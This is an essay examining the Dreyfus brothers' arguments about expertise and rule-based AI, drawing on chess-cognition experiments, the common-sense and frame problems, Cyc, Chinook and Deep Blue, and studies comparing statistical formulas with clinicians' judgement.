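The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did much of the early work on how chess players think. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he explains that he gave players unfamiliar positions from real games between 1938 and 1943 and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. According to Gobet's summary in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the best players did not consider many more moves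 than weaker experts but found the promising ones much sooner. De Groot thought Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Strong players can also remember a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that these players see the board as groups of pieces, or "chunks", not as separate pieces. Simon, who had also worked on GPS, thought this explained intuition. Over years of practice, a player learns many patterns and the moves that often work with them. Recognising a pattern brings the move to mind, without the player having to work it out again.

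This is close to the brothers' picture of an expert who responds to thousands of familiar situations. But Simon described each link between a pattern and a move as a production rule, like those in MYCIN and XCON, so part of the dispute is about whether a very specific, unconscious association counts as a rule. The brothers also had a more substantial objection, which Gobet and Chassy discuss in *Expertise and Intuition*. A chess position contains several chunks that may each suggest a different move, and Simon had not explained how the player chooses among these moves. The brothers thought a player remembers the position as "an unanalyzable whole".

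Gobet, who had worked with Simon, helped write CHUMP, a program that tested how well chess could be played using patterns alone. It learned from masters' games which moves went with which groups of pieces, and it chose a move based on how many patterns suggested it and how often it had gone with them. This gave the program a way to choose among the suggested moves, but it played badly because it could not look ahead. Its poor play is weak evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' account, since it had learned only a small part of what chess experts know.

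### The Kaplan experiment

Stuart Dreyfus tried to test intuition directly. He had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess against a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one per second. The brothers report that Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games, although the adding fully occupied his analytical mind.

The Dreyfus brothers do not give the number of games, the scores or the players' ratings. Gobet and Chassy point out that they also do not compare Kaplan's moves with his normal play, or consider whether the unusual conditions affected his opponent. The opponent also had only five seconds a move, so neither player had much time to calculate. The brothers simply assume that adding numbers left Kaplan unable to think ahead. The experiment suggests that a very strong player can still choose decent moves while distracted,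 but it does not suggest that analysis would have added nothing.

A better-controlled 1995 study by Robbins and colleagues found that a second task made players' moves substantially worse if it interfered with the part of memory that directs attention. The study used tactical positions, which call for precise short-term calculation, so one could argue that Kaplan managed by relying on long-term strategy. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters has moments when tactics are crucial.

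### Does thinking longer help?

If experts rely mainly on intuition, having less time to think should not hurt them much. Chabris and Hearst (2003) tested this with games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both rapid chess and blindfold chess, in which they could not see the position. They compared these with slower games between the same players. A computer counted a move as a blunder if it was generally at least a pawn and a half worse than the best move available. Gobet reports the figures:

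| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The difference was statistically significant between classical and rapid chess, but not between rapid and blindfold chess. In 40-move games, a player would blunder about once every five games in classical chess and slightly more than once every four games in rapid chess.

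Gobet thinks this supports pattern recognition, because grandmasters with less than a sixth of the time made only 36.5 percent more blunders. He would have expected a larger increase if search were the key to their skill. But even a computer's search depth grows slowly with time. At 35 legal moves a turn, a sixfold cut in time reduces it by about half a ply without alpha-beta pruning, and by about one ply with alpha-beta and perfect move ordering. So search could be important even though the quality of play fell only modestly. Gobet's stronger objections are that the computer detected only gross errors, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

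Other studies show how much chess skill survives without much thinking. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined games in which each player had five minutes for all their moves. Gobet and Chassy report that performance in speed chess shared 81 percent of its variance with players' ordinary ratings. The same people therefore tend to be good at both, although they could all play worse moves in speed chess. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Kasparov played only slightly below his normal rating when he faced several strong opponents at once.

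In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) compared the move chess players first preferred with the one they finally chose. They used tactical problems with a clear best move and had a chess program score the answers. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly by thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This tests deliberation more directly than comparing fast games with slow ones, because it compares each player's final choice with that player's own first impression. The result may not apply to strategic positions without one clear answer.

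However, a more recent analysis found that players' quicker moves were more likely to match the first choice of the chess program Stockfish, according to Silicon Canals. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which may come from memory. Players may think longest when intuition has failed to supply a good move. If so, the finding shows when experts trust their intuition, but not that they would have played better by thinking for less time.

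### Critics and replies

Gobet and Chassy accept that intuition is important, but they object that the Dreyfus brothers neglect analysis and do not explain how an intuitive view of a position guides the search for a move. They also doubt that expertise develops from the abstract to the concrete, because experts in physics classify problems by their underlying principles, while novices concentrate on superficial details. Someone can also be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The brothers recognised this, but Gobet and Chassy argue that it makes the stages only a suggestive description, which weakens one of the theory's main contributions.

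The philosopher Barbara Montero objects to the claim that experts do not think. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2019), she uses experimental results to argue that players deliberate consciously even in games where each side has only one minute. This counts against the strongest statements in the draft, but it would not refute a more moderate claim that experts choose moves mainly by intuition, because a player could deliberate consciously without choosing a better move as a result.

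In 2018, Gobet accused the brothers of holding that experts neither search nor use analytical thinking. Dreyfus and Rousse called this "a complete caricature". They pointed out that *Mind Over Machine* has a section on deliberative rationality, and that the book's best-known claim, that experts do what normally works, begins with the qualification "when things are proceeding normally". They are right about the book, but Gobet's reading is understandable because Stuart left deliberative rationality out of his 2004 summary and remarked there that an expert does not even think.

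Their reply does not fully resolve the disagreement. Dreyfus and Rousse also quote a 1982 paper in which Stuart argued that looking ahead is "not crucial to performance" in chess, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. The later experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for tactics. Stuart also argued that chess is unusual because a position contains everything relevant to the game. A player can therefore judge an imagined future position as easily as the present one, while a manager or a nurse cannot do the same in their work. If so, both Kaplan's success and the evidence that grandmasters benefit from calculation may reveal little about other experts.

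Some evidence comes from outside chess. Gobet and Chassy cite research on fire commanders, who often settle on a good course of action without considering alternatives. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) describes two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on telling real designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. The researchers chose tasks that are hard to break into parts, where the brothers' account should work best.

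## The argument that rules cannot settle what is relevant

Hubert Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that rules alone cannot pick out which facts matter in a situation. His argument predates the experiments on chess players, and it concerns understanding that a four-year-old already has rather than unusual skill. If he was right, a program that only applies rules to facts will never understand everyday life.

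### A present that has to go back

In a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus borrowed an example from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program to answer questions about children's stories. Penny and Janet go shopping for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back.

The difficulty is working out what "it" refers to. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, which will go back to the shop. Grammar alone would suggest the kite Penny mentioned last, which is the one Jack already owns.

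A programmer can give the computer a "frame" for birthday parties, a stored outline of what normally happens at them. The frame supplies facts the story leaves out, such as that the kite is a present for Jack, but it does not determine which kite goes back. The programmer might therefore add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing, though it is unclear whether this rule belongs with birthdays, toys or gifts. The rule is also false, because people are happy to have more banknotes, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have their own exceptions, since a child may already have too many marbles and would probably want only one giant cookie.

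The common-sense knowledge problem, as Dreyfus called it, is the difficulty of stating the everyday understanding that people take for granted, and of using it when it is relevant.

### The regress of rules

Applied to the kite, the argument of the 1972 book runs as follows:

1. An everyday rule holds only under normal conditions. "If someone already has a thing, a second one should go back" works for kites but not for marbles.
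2. Anyone who applies the rule has to recognise whether conditions are normal, and has to know which facts bear on this. It matters whether Jack's old kite is torn, but not what he had for breakfast.
3. This recognition comes either from another rule or from an understanding that is not a rule.
4. Another rule, such as "a second one is welcome if people use the thing in quantity", also holds only under normal conditions. Applying it takes a further rule, and so on without end.
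5. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point they must rely on an understanding that is not a rule.
6. A digital computer can stop the regress only by starting from facts that have the same meaning and importance in every situation.
7. Everyday life does not supply such facts, so a program that works by rules cannot do what Jack's friends do.

The regress ends when a machine responds to something without consulting a rule. A card reader responds this way to a hole in a punched card, much as a young herring gull starts feeding when it sees a red spot. Dreyfus did not claim that the regress leaves computers stuck. He objected that nothing in Jack's birthday works like a hole in a card. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that everyday life has no facts that work this way, which is much harder to establish than the regress.

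### Facts and situations

The best evidence for that claim came from machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a playpen, and readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big pens, playpens and toy boxes are. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, proposed giving the program enough everyday physics to rule out the writing instrument.

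Dreyfus replied that the same sentence, whispered in a James Bond film, might well refer to a fountain pen. The usual sizes of pens and boxes have not changed, but they no longer determine which kind of pen is meant. The reader has to know what kind of situation this is before deciding how to interpret the facts.

A program could try to identify the situation first, but only from facts such as who is present, what they are wearing, the temperature and the day of the week. Any of these might matter, and the program needs a wider context to tell which ones do. Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist at MIT, suggested arranging contexts in a tree and working down from the widest one, which he took to be a shared culture. Dreyfus thought this only moved the difficulty to the top of the tree, because people are already living a human life and do not identify it from a list of features.

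Dreyfus considered one other solution. People seem to carry their expectations from one situation into the next, so they never start from nothing, and a program might do the same. But this does not explain how the first situation began. A programmer could perhaps build in a few responses like a baby's and let the machine learn the rest. Dreyfus conceded that this "might be a way out", though he saw no AI researcher trying it and did not understand how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones.

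The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the example of a gambler who reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and bets on another horse. A program might contain the fact that people often do badly after a bereavement, but nobody would have filed it under horse racing, because it bears on almost everything people do. If the program instead retrieves everything connected with men and horses, it will also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs. Checking every fact for its effect on the race would take too long, and if the program skips some, it will sometimes miss the one that matters.

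This is a fair description of a problem programmers had in 1972, but people have it too, since most gamblers do not read the death notices. In 1973, a reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books objected that Dreyfus seemed to require machines always to be at least as intelligent as people sometimes are. The example shows only that people can sometimes notice an unexpected fact and see its importance.

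### The four assumptions

Dreyfus thought AI researchers were confident despite disappointing results because they took four things for granted:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information in separate steps, using something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- **Epistemological:** people's knowledge, and any behaviour that is not random, can be put into formal rules that a computer could use to reproduce it.
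- **Ontological:** everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of the situation.

The argument about relevance is against the epistemological assumption, but it succeeds only if the ontological assumption is also false. If the everyday world consisted of facts with fixed significance, a program could start from those facts and the regress would end. Dreyfus acknowledged this and called the ontological assumption the deepest of the four.

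The argument does not depend on the biological assumption being false, although Dreyfus thought it was. He pointed to evidence that the rate at which a nerve cell fires may carry the information, in which case individual pulses do not work like the digits in a computer. If he was wrong, that would still not help a programmer write rules about birthday presents, because a brain made of switches might be a mass of randomly connected cells with no such rules in it.

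It also does not matter whether people follow rules unconsciously. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves, and the right curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this formula, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose they use it unconsciously, but an engineer could still put it into a machine. Brey notes that some AI researchers never claimed to imitate human thought, but all varieties of symbolic, rule-based AI shared the epistemological assumption. An argument against the psychological assumption alone would not have applied to many of these varieties.

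### What Dreyfus took from other philosophers

The regress comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what rules people use for applying their rules. He thought explanations stop when everyone involved finds it obvious how to go on, and that this depends on a "form of life", the habits and reactions that people share. He also remarked that familiarity hides the most important aspects of things from people. A programmer who tries to list everything people know about presents will tend to leave out whatever is too obvious to notice.

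Martin Heidegger supplied the alternative to a world of separate facts. In his account, people first meet things as equipment for doing something, and each thing makes sense only together with others. Dreyfus gives Heidegger's example of the direction indicator on a car, which means nothing apart from roads, drivers and traffic rules. People who already have a purpose do not have to search a list for what is relevant, because they see their surroundings in terms of that purpose from the start. (Heidegger also wrote critically of "calculating thought", a phrase very close to the brothers' later "calculative rationality".)

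Dreyfus took from Maurice Merleau-Ponty the idea that this ability depends on having a body, which can move skilfully through the world without first analysing it. This idea matters less to the argument about relevance, which would also apply to a robot that had a body but was controlled by rules.

The review in The New York Review of Books has a good objection to Dreyfus's use of Wittgenstein. The reviewer accepted that justifications come to an end in facts about how people live, and that people catch on to some things and not others. But he saw no reason why such facts should be impossible to explain, or why a programmer could not build an adequate version of them into a machine. Dreyfus had shown that people's understanding does not rest on more and more rules, but not that nobody could find out what it does rest on.

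### The frame problem in logic and the wider problem of relevance

Philosophers sometimes call all of this "the frame problem", but the term originally had a much narrower meaning. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a difficulty in using formal logic to reason about actions. (It has nothing to do with the frame for a birthday party.)

Suppose a program stores the facts that Janet's kite is red and that she carries it from the shop to Jack's house. Using its rule about carrying, the program can infer that the kite is now at the house. In ordinary logic, it cannot infer that the kite is still red, that Jack is still the same age or that the shop is still standing unless someone states that carrying the kite doesn't change these things. A program with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties has 100,000 pairs to cover, and nearly all of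 the statements would record only that the action leaves the property unchanged.

Logicians first tried a general default that things stay as they are unless something changes them, but this was surprisingly hard to state. In a well-known puzzle from the 1980s, somebody loads a gun, waits and fires. The formal rules allowed the conclusion that the gun became unloaded during the wait, because this also kept the number of changes low.

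Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, published a neater solution for a large class of cases in 1991. The programmer writes one rule for each property:

*The property holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action did not make it false.*

The kite is at Jack's house if someone has just taken it there, or if it was already there and nobody has removed it. A thousand properties now need about a thousand such rules, though each rule has to mention the actions that affect its property. The method assumes that someone has listed all those actions.

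So the narrow problem has technical solutions, at least where people have settled the actions and properties beforehand. The same methods do not solve the wider problem of deciding which actions, properties and facts deserve attention. Dreyfus had criticised McCarthy's formal system on this point. McCarthy treated "being at home" as a physical state, like being inside a certain building. But a man is at home when he is in his back garden, and he is not at home in a house he has bought but not yet moved into. Reiter's rule can track whether someone is at home only after somebody has decided what that means.

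McCarthy reviewed a later edition of Dreyfus's book in 1996 and defended the use of logic in AI. The logicians' best answer to the regress is default reasoning, which he had helped to develop. A program can assume that conditions are normal unless it has information to the contrary, so it can use the rule about second kites without checking every possible exception. This is a real answer to the claim that each rule needs another rule to determine when it applies, but the programmer must still specify what counts as information to the contrary and decide between conflicting defaults, such as that children do not usually want a second kite and that they usually want more toys.

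### Papert's equations and the sealed machine

The most aggressive reply came before the book and answered papers that Dreyfus had published from 1965 to 1967. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, accused him of treating his own failure to imagine a procedure as proof that none could exist. Papert called this the "unthinkable fallacy".

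Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in a circle when translating, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the meanings of the words. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Adding these equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Yet the same reasoning would imply that nobody could solve them, because finding x requires y and finding y requires x. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that separated a drawing into solid objects. Where one line met another in a T, the program could not determine from that junction alone which side was background, so it combined many ambiguous junctions to work this out.

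Papert was right that mutual dependence is not a vicious circle, so this part of Dreyfus's case fails. But someone had already told the solver that there were two unknowns and how they were related, and Guzman had already decided that T-junctions were worth looking for. The betting example has no such list of unknowns. Papert's reply addresses ambiguity among known possibilities but doesn't explain how a program would find those possibilities.

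Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL project was milder in his 1972 review of the book, which he thought had interesting philosophy but a badly reasoned attack on AI. DENDRAL counted against the claim that AI had achieved nothing, but it is poor evidence against the argument about relevance, because people had chosen the relevant facts for it in advance. In his lecture, Dreyfus attributed the success of DENDRAL and MYCIN to their being narrow in this way.

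Papert had another, stronger objection. A computer's basic instructions move numbers between places in its memory and contain no reference to the program's subject. Papert imagined a sealed machine sorting blocks into two stacks. Observers could easily describe roughly what it was doing, but they might never find the exact criterion it used. If they did not know that the machine was a computer running a program, they might conclude that no program could imitate it.

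A program can therefore follow rules at a low level without containing any rules about the skill it displays, so a computer might recognise an unwanted present even if nobody can write down the rules for doing so. Dreyfus partly anticipated this. He accepted that a computer could in principle solve the equations that describe a brain, but he doubted that the calculation would ever be feasible, and he argued that such a machine would process information about the brain's chemistry, not about the world. This distinction matters to a psychologist who wants to explain human thought, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether the machine will pick the right kite.

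Dreyfus stated the argument as one about digital computers in general, but only a narrower claim survives, about programs in which people write down everyday knowledge as facts and rules. By the time they wrote *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) were directing their criticism mainly at such programs. They wrote that everyday understanding had "turned out not to be capturable in terms of rules and features". They treated neural networks, which learn from examples without a programmer's theory of the subject, as a separate case with its own problems. Whether language models, which also learn from examples, have common sense is another separate question.

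### Cyc, or writing it all down

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the most determined attempt to write down common sense, in Austin, Texas, in 1984. Lenat thought expert systems failed on unfamiliar cases because they lacked everyday knowledge. He planned to have people enter that knowledge by hand, in a formal language, until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Dreyfus (1998), in *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98*, placed Cyc in a line that began with the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who had described concepts as hierarchies of rules governing other rules, and continued through Minsky's frames.

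According to Dreyfus, Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if well organised, should be enough for very great intelligence. He told anyone who was not convinced to multiply by ten. Cyc eventually contained more than twenty million statements, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work. This is more than Minsky's highest figure, although one of his "pieces of knowledge" may not correspond to one statement in Cyc.

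Cyc's designers also had to deal with context, so they divided its knowledge into sections called microtheories. The statement that vampires exist could then be true in the microtheory about Dracula but not in the one about ordinary life. This method is similar to Weizenbaum's tree of contexts, and it kept contradictory statements apart well enough for the program to work. But someone still had to choose the right microtheory for a question, or write rules for choosing it.

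Government agencies and companies used Cyc for tasks such as combining databases and analysing intelligence reports, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers search patient records. In these jobs the customer had largely decided what was relevant, as chemists had for DENDRAL. Cyc's developers had entered so much knowledge by hand because they wanted the program to eventually acquire most of its knowledge by reading, but it never became able to do so.

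Lenat did not regard this as a failure of the idea. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, published shortly before his death, he argued that language models need the kind of explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning that Cyc has. Yuxi Liu, who published a long history of the project in 2025, judged that it had failed. That verdict seems right by the standard of Lenat's original goal. Dreyfus would have predicted this result, but the project could also have failed because the knowledge was too expensive to enter or the program too slow to use it. Dreyfus's argument implies that entering more knowledge would never have been enough, and Cyc's failure cannot prove this because the list was unfinished.

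## Whether calculation stayed below expert level

Besides their argument about relevance, which concerns things a four-year-old understands, the Dreyfus brothers made a claim about professional skill, which is easier to test because it is about results. They wrote that in every field with experienced experts, a computer can outdo a beginner and be usefully competent, but it "cannot rival the very experts whose facts and supposed heuristics it is processing".

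Taken literally, this covers only programs that apply experts' own rules. But the brothers also applied it to game-playing programs that relied mostly on search, and their contrast between intuition and calculation suggests that any kind of calculation should fall short of an expert. There are therefore three claims to test:

- A program that applies the rules experts have stated cannot perform as well as those experts.
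- A program that searches through possibilities cannot perform as well as an expert.
- A formula fitted to past outcomes cannot perform as well as an expert.

MYCIN is the clearest counterexample to the claim that programs following stated rules stay below expert level. Its prescriptions did at least as well as the Stanford faculty's in the blind test, so a program built from experts' rules can match experts in a narrow field. DENDRAL, by its makers' account, only rivalled non-experts, and neither program clearly surpassed the best experts.

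### Samuel's checkers program and Chinook

The brothers' main example of a program stuck below expert level was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, then at IBM, decided to write in 1947. By their account, he asked checkers masters for their rules of thumb and programmed a computer to follow them, which produced one of the best expert systems ever built. Feigenbaum had written that it played championship checkers by 1961. But Samuel told an interviewer that it had once beaten a state champion, who then "turned around and defeated the program in six mail games". After 35 years of work, it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. Samuel feared that bringing in more experts would help less and less.

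The brothers were right to correct Feigenbaum, but Hubert had earlier described the same checkers program differently. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote that it neither imitated human thinking nor used heuristic search. It searched a tree of moves, scored the final positions and chose a move, which is roughly what Deep Blue did later. He placed checkers in the area where AI had had "its only unqualified successes". By 1972 he had moved the game into a harder category, along with chess. The brothers described the program as an expert system that failed to equal the experts only in their later work.

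The earlier description is more accurate. Samuel mainly wanted his program to learn, and it adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula. It also ran on very slow hardware. One computer he used in the early 1960s could do about 15 million additions a minute. The program's weak play could have come from shallow search or poor learning, so it is not good evidence about what happens when a machine follows experts' rules.

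The example was also out of date. Its thirty-five years, counted from 1947, end in 1982, and Samuel died in 1990, but the brothers' draft of about 1997 still describes him as bringing in expert players. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) still said that the project had stalled below expert level.

By then a different checkers program, Chinook, had been world man-machine champion for more than three years. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta had begun work on it in 1989. It usually searched at least 19 plies deep and could look up the correct result of many endings in a database. In 1990 it earned the right to challenge for the human world championship. The checkers federations refused to sanction the match, so a new title was created for contests between people and machines.

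Marion Tinsley, the world champion, won the first match against Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with the other games drawn. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were draws, and Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health. He died of cancer eight months later. Chinook therefore became champion without winning a match against him. When it retired in 1997, its rating was 200 points above that of the best human player. A player with that lead is expected to score about 75 percent of the points in a match.

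In 2007, Schaeffer's group announced that they had solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. One calculation worked backwards from finished games to find the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. Another worked forwards from the opening until it reached positions with known results. The forward search did not have to examine every possible game, because proving that a player can avoid losing takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. A program that uses this proof cannot lose from the normal starting position, however good its opponent's intuition is.

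### What Dreyfus had claimed about chess

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to a popular story, he had earlier said that computers would never play chess. Papert mocked him for the loss in a 1968 reply, which has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" with a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus admits the defeat in his 1972 book and calls himself "a rank amateur".

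But the story comes from a sentence in the 1965 report, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", which fairly described the programs of the time. The program Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Dreyfus also exempted formal games from his argument as early as 1965, though only in principle. A chess program has to leave some moves unexamined, but he called this "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. He made no such allowance for betting on horses. The 1972 book divides intelligent activities into four kinds:

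| Kind of activity | Example | Dreyfus's view of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Learning nonsense syllables | They can do it |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses | They can do it |
| Complex formal | Chess | They can do it in principle, but not in practice |
| Nonformal | Riddles, everyday language | They cannot do it, even in principle |

So his theory included the exemption well before Deep Blue. But his description of complex formal activities such as chess as "in fact intractable" was also a prediction, and it proved wrong.

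Dreyfus's reasoning was better than the prediction. He thought a program would need to define terms such as "danger" to score positions well. A piece under attack may be safe if a less valuable piece defends it, or if capturing it would allow a checkmate. The definition might also have to cover which player is ahead and who is attacking, and some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the definition only as precise as the position requires. In his view, a program must either stop at a crude definition and play crudely, or keep refining the definition until it becomes circular.

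Deep Blue's designers accepted definitions that were crude by this standard and relied on search to compensate. If capturing a piece allows a checkmate a few moves later, the definition of danger does not have to cover that case, because the program finds the checkmate by trying the capture. Dreyfus had even noticed some evidence for this approach. In a footnote to the 1965 report, he wrote that programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two.

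In 1972, Hubert Dreyfus expected that better chess programs would need something like a master's sense of which areas of the board are promising or threatening. Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games over the previous two years, which he thought was "just what one would expect" given the limits of digital computers. But he said that how far such programs could go was an empirical question. He also suggested that a chess player using a computer to work out the details would be a formidable opponent.

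### The argument with Dennett

On 12 May 1997, the day after Deep Blue won the match, Dreyfus discussed it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dreyfus said "everybody knew that eventually computers would win at chess", because the game is cut off from the rest of human life and a fast enough machine can run through the possibilities. He thought the result had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world.

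Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had never said this and had always accepted that a computer could in principle play at world-champion level.

Dreyfus was right about what he had written, but "everybody knew" is hard to reconcile with his 1972 book, which cites the failure to produce a chess champion as evidence that AI was in trouble. In their draft from about the time of the match, the brothers still wrote that "master-level performance has remained out of reach", and they made no exception for games. Deep Thought had already played at grandmaster level in tournaments. So Dreyfus did not invent the exemption after the fact, but he had stopped mentioning that he once expected chess programs to get stuck.

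(He was not the only one to misjudge them. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an AI researcher and not the McDermott who built XCON, admits that after Kasparov's win in 1996 he told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.)

Dreyfus and Dennett agreed on more than the accusation suggests. Dreyfus accepted that a machine should be judged by its performance, not by whether it thinks as people do, but he wanted to see that performance outside a closed, formal game. Dennett conceded, largely for Dreyfus's reasons, that chess programs were a side branch of AI, and he found a humanoid robot called Cog more interesting. He asked Dreyfus to name something Cog could never do. Dreyfus answered that it would never understand natural language if it worked by symbolic rules, but he made no such prediction about a machine that imitated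 the brain's neurons.

The exemption still weakens the brothers' account of expertise, because they used chess grandmasters as a leading example of intuition that goes beyond calculation. Deep Blue shows that a machine without intuition can perform a skill that depends on intuition in people, though it does not show that grandmasters secretly calculate. Only evidence from outside games can show whether this also happens where the relevant facts are not fixed in advance.

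### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were collecting evidence on this before AI existed as a field. In 1954, Paul Meehl, a researcher and practising psychotherapist, compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a student would fail or a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction, a person considers the information and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines the information in the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the person.

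In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of a much larger set of studies, all on human health and behaviour. The formulas were somewhat more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in a large minority of studies and about as well in most of the rest. Clinicians did substantially better in only a few. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which is where one might expect intuition to help most.

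Many of these formulas are very simple. Suppose a university wants to predict how well applicants will do, using their admissions test scores, their earlier grades and how selective their previous college was. To put the three factors on the same scale, it measures each in standard deviations (a typical distance from the average). If the average test score is 600 and the standard deviation is 80, a score of 680 counts as +1.

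A statistician then looks at past students and finds the weights that best predict how they did. Suppose these are 0.5 for the test, 0.3 for grades and 0.2 for the college. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on the test and in grades, with an average college, scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The table compares this method with simply adding up the three factors. All the figures are made up.

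| Applicant | Test | Grades | College | Score with fitted weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −2.5 |

Both methods rank A first and D last. They differ only on B and C, who are each strong in one respect and weak in another.

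The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that equal weights often predict about as well as fitted ones, and better than experts do. One reason is that useful factors tend to go together, so applicants like B and C are less common than applicants who are fairly good or fairly bad all round. Another is that weights fitted to a small number of past students partly reflect chance. Dawes studied a real admissions committee using these same three factors, and a formula predicted the faculty's later ratings of students better than the committee's ratings had.

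A result Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 is even more awkward for the Dreyfus brothers. Clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements without using the correct diagnoses. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It gave each test result the clinician's usual weight, but did so consistently from one patient to the next.

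This comes close to a machine that beats experts with their own rules. Goldberg avoided the problem Socrates had with Euthyphro by inferring the rule from the clinicians' judgements instead of asking them to state it. The resulting formula did better on this task than the clinicians it copied, but that does not show that clinicians add up weighted scores in their heads.

### Who chose the factors?

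A defender of the brothers can object that people did the hard part when they decided that grades matter and eye colour does not, and then turned each applicant's history into numbers. Dawes agreed, writing with Bernard Corrigan that the whole trick is to decide which variables to look at and then to know how to add.

But the people in these studies usually had the same facts as the formula, and sometimes more, so the studies were a fair test of which combines the facts better. Experienced professionals often claim to have this skill of weighing everything up and seeing the case as a whole. The evidence supports Dreyfus's view that a formula cannot find the relevant facts itself, but it goes against the brothers' view that experts get more out of those facts than a calculation can.

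Sometimes a calculation omits a fact that turns out to be decisive. Dreyfus granted in 1965 that a machine given a horse's age, jockey and past performance might do "perhaps better than an average handicapper". But its data would not include the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the fight the jockey had just had with the owner. In a similar example from Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

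Dreyfus rightly concluded that the machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but it can still do better over a hundred races. People gain from overriding a formula only if they recognise real exceptions without inventing too many others. Meehl thought clinicians saw exceptions far too often, and the studies support him, because clinicians who could take special circumstances into account still did no better on average.

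### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuition of fire commanders, published a paper on when to trust experts. They had expected to disagree but mostly did not. Intuition is trustworthy, they concluded, if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough that the available signs reliably indicate what will happen or what to do.
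- The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, and so has had a chance to learn these signs.

An expert's confidence is not good evidence that these conditions were met, because people can feel just as sure when there was nothing reliable to learn.

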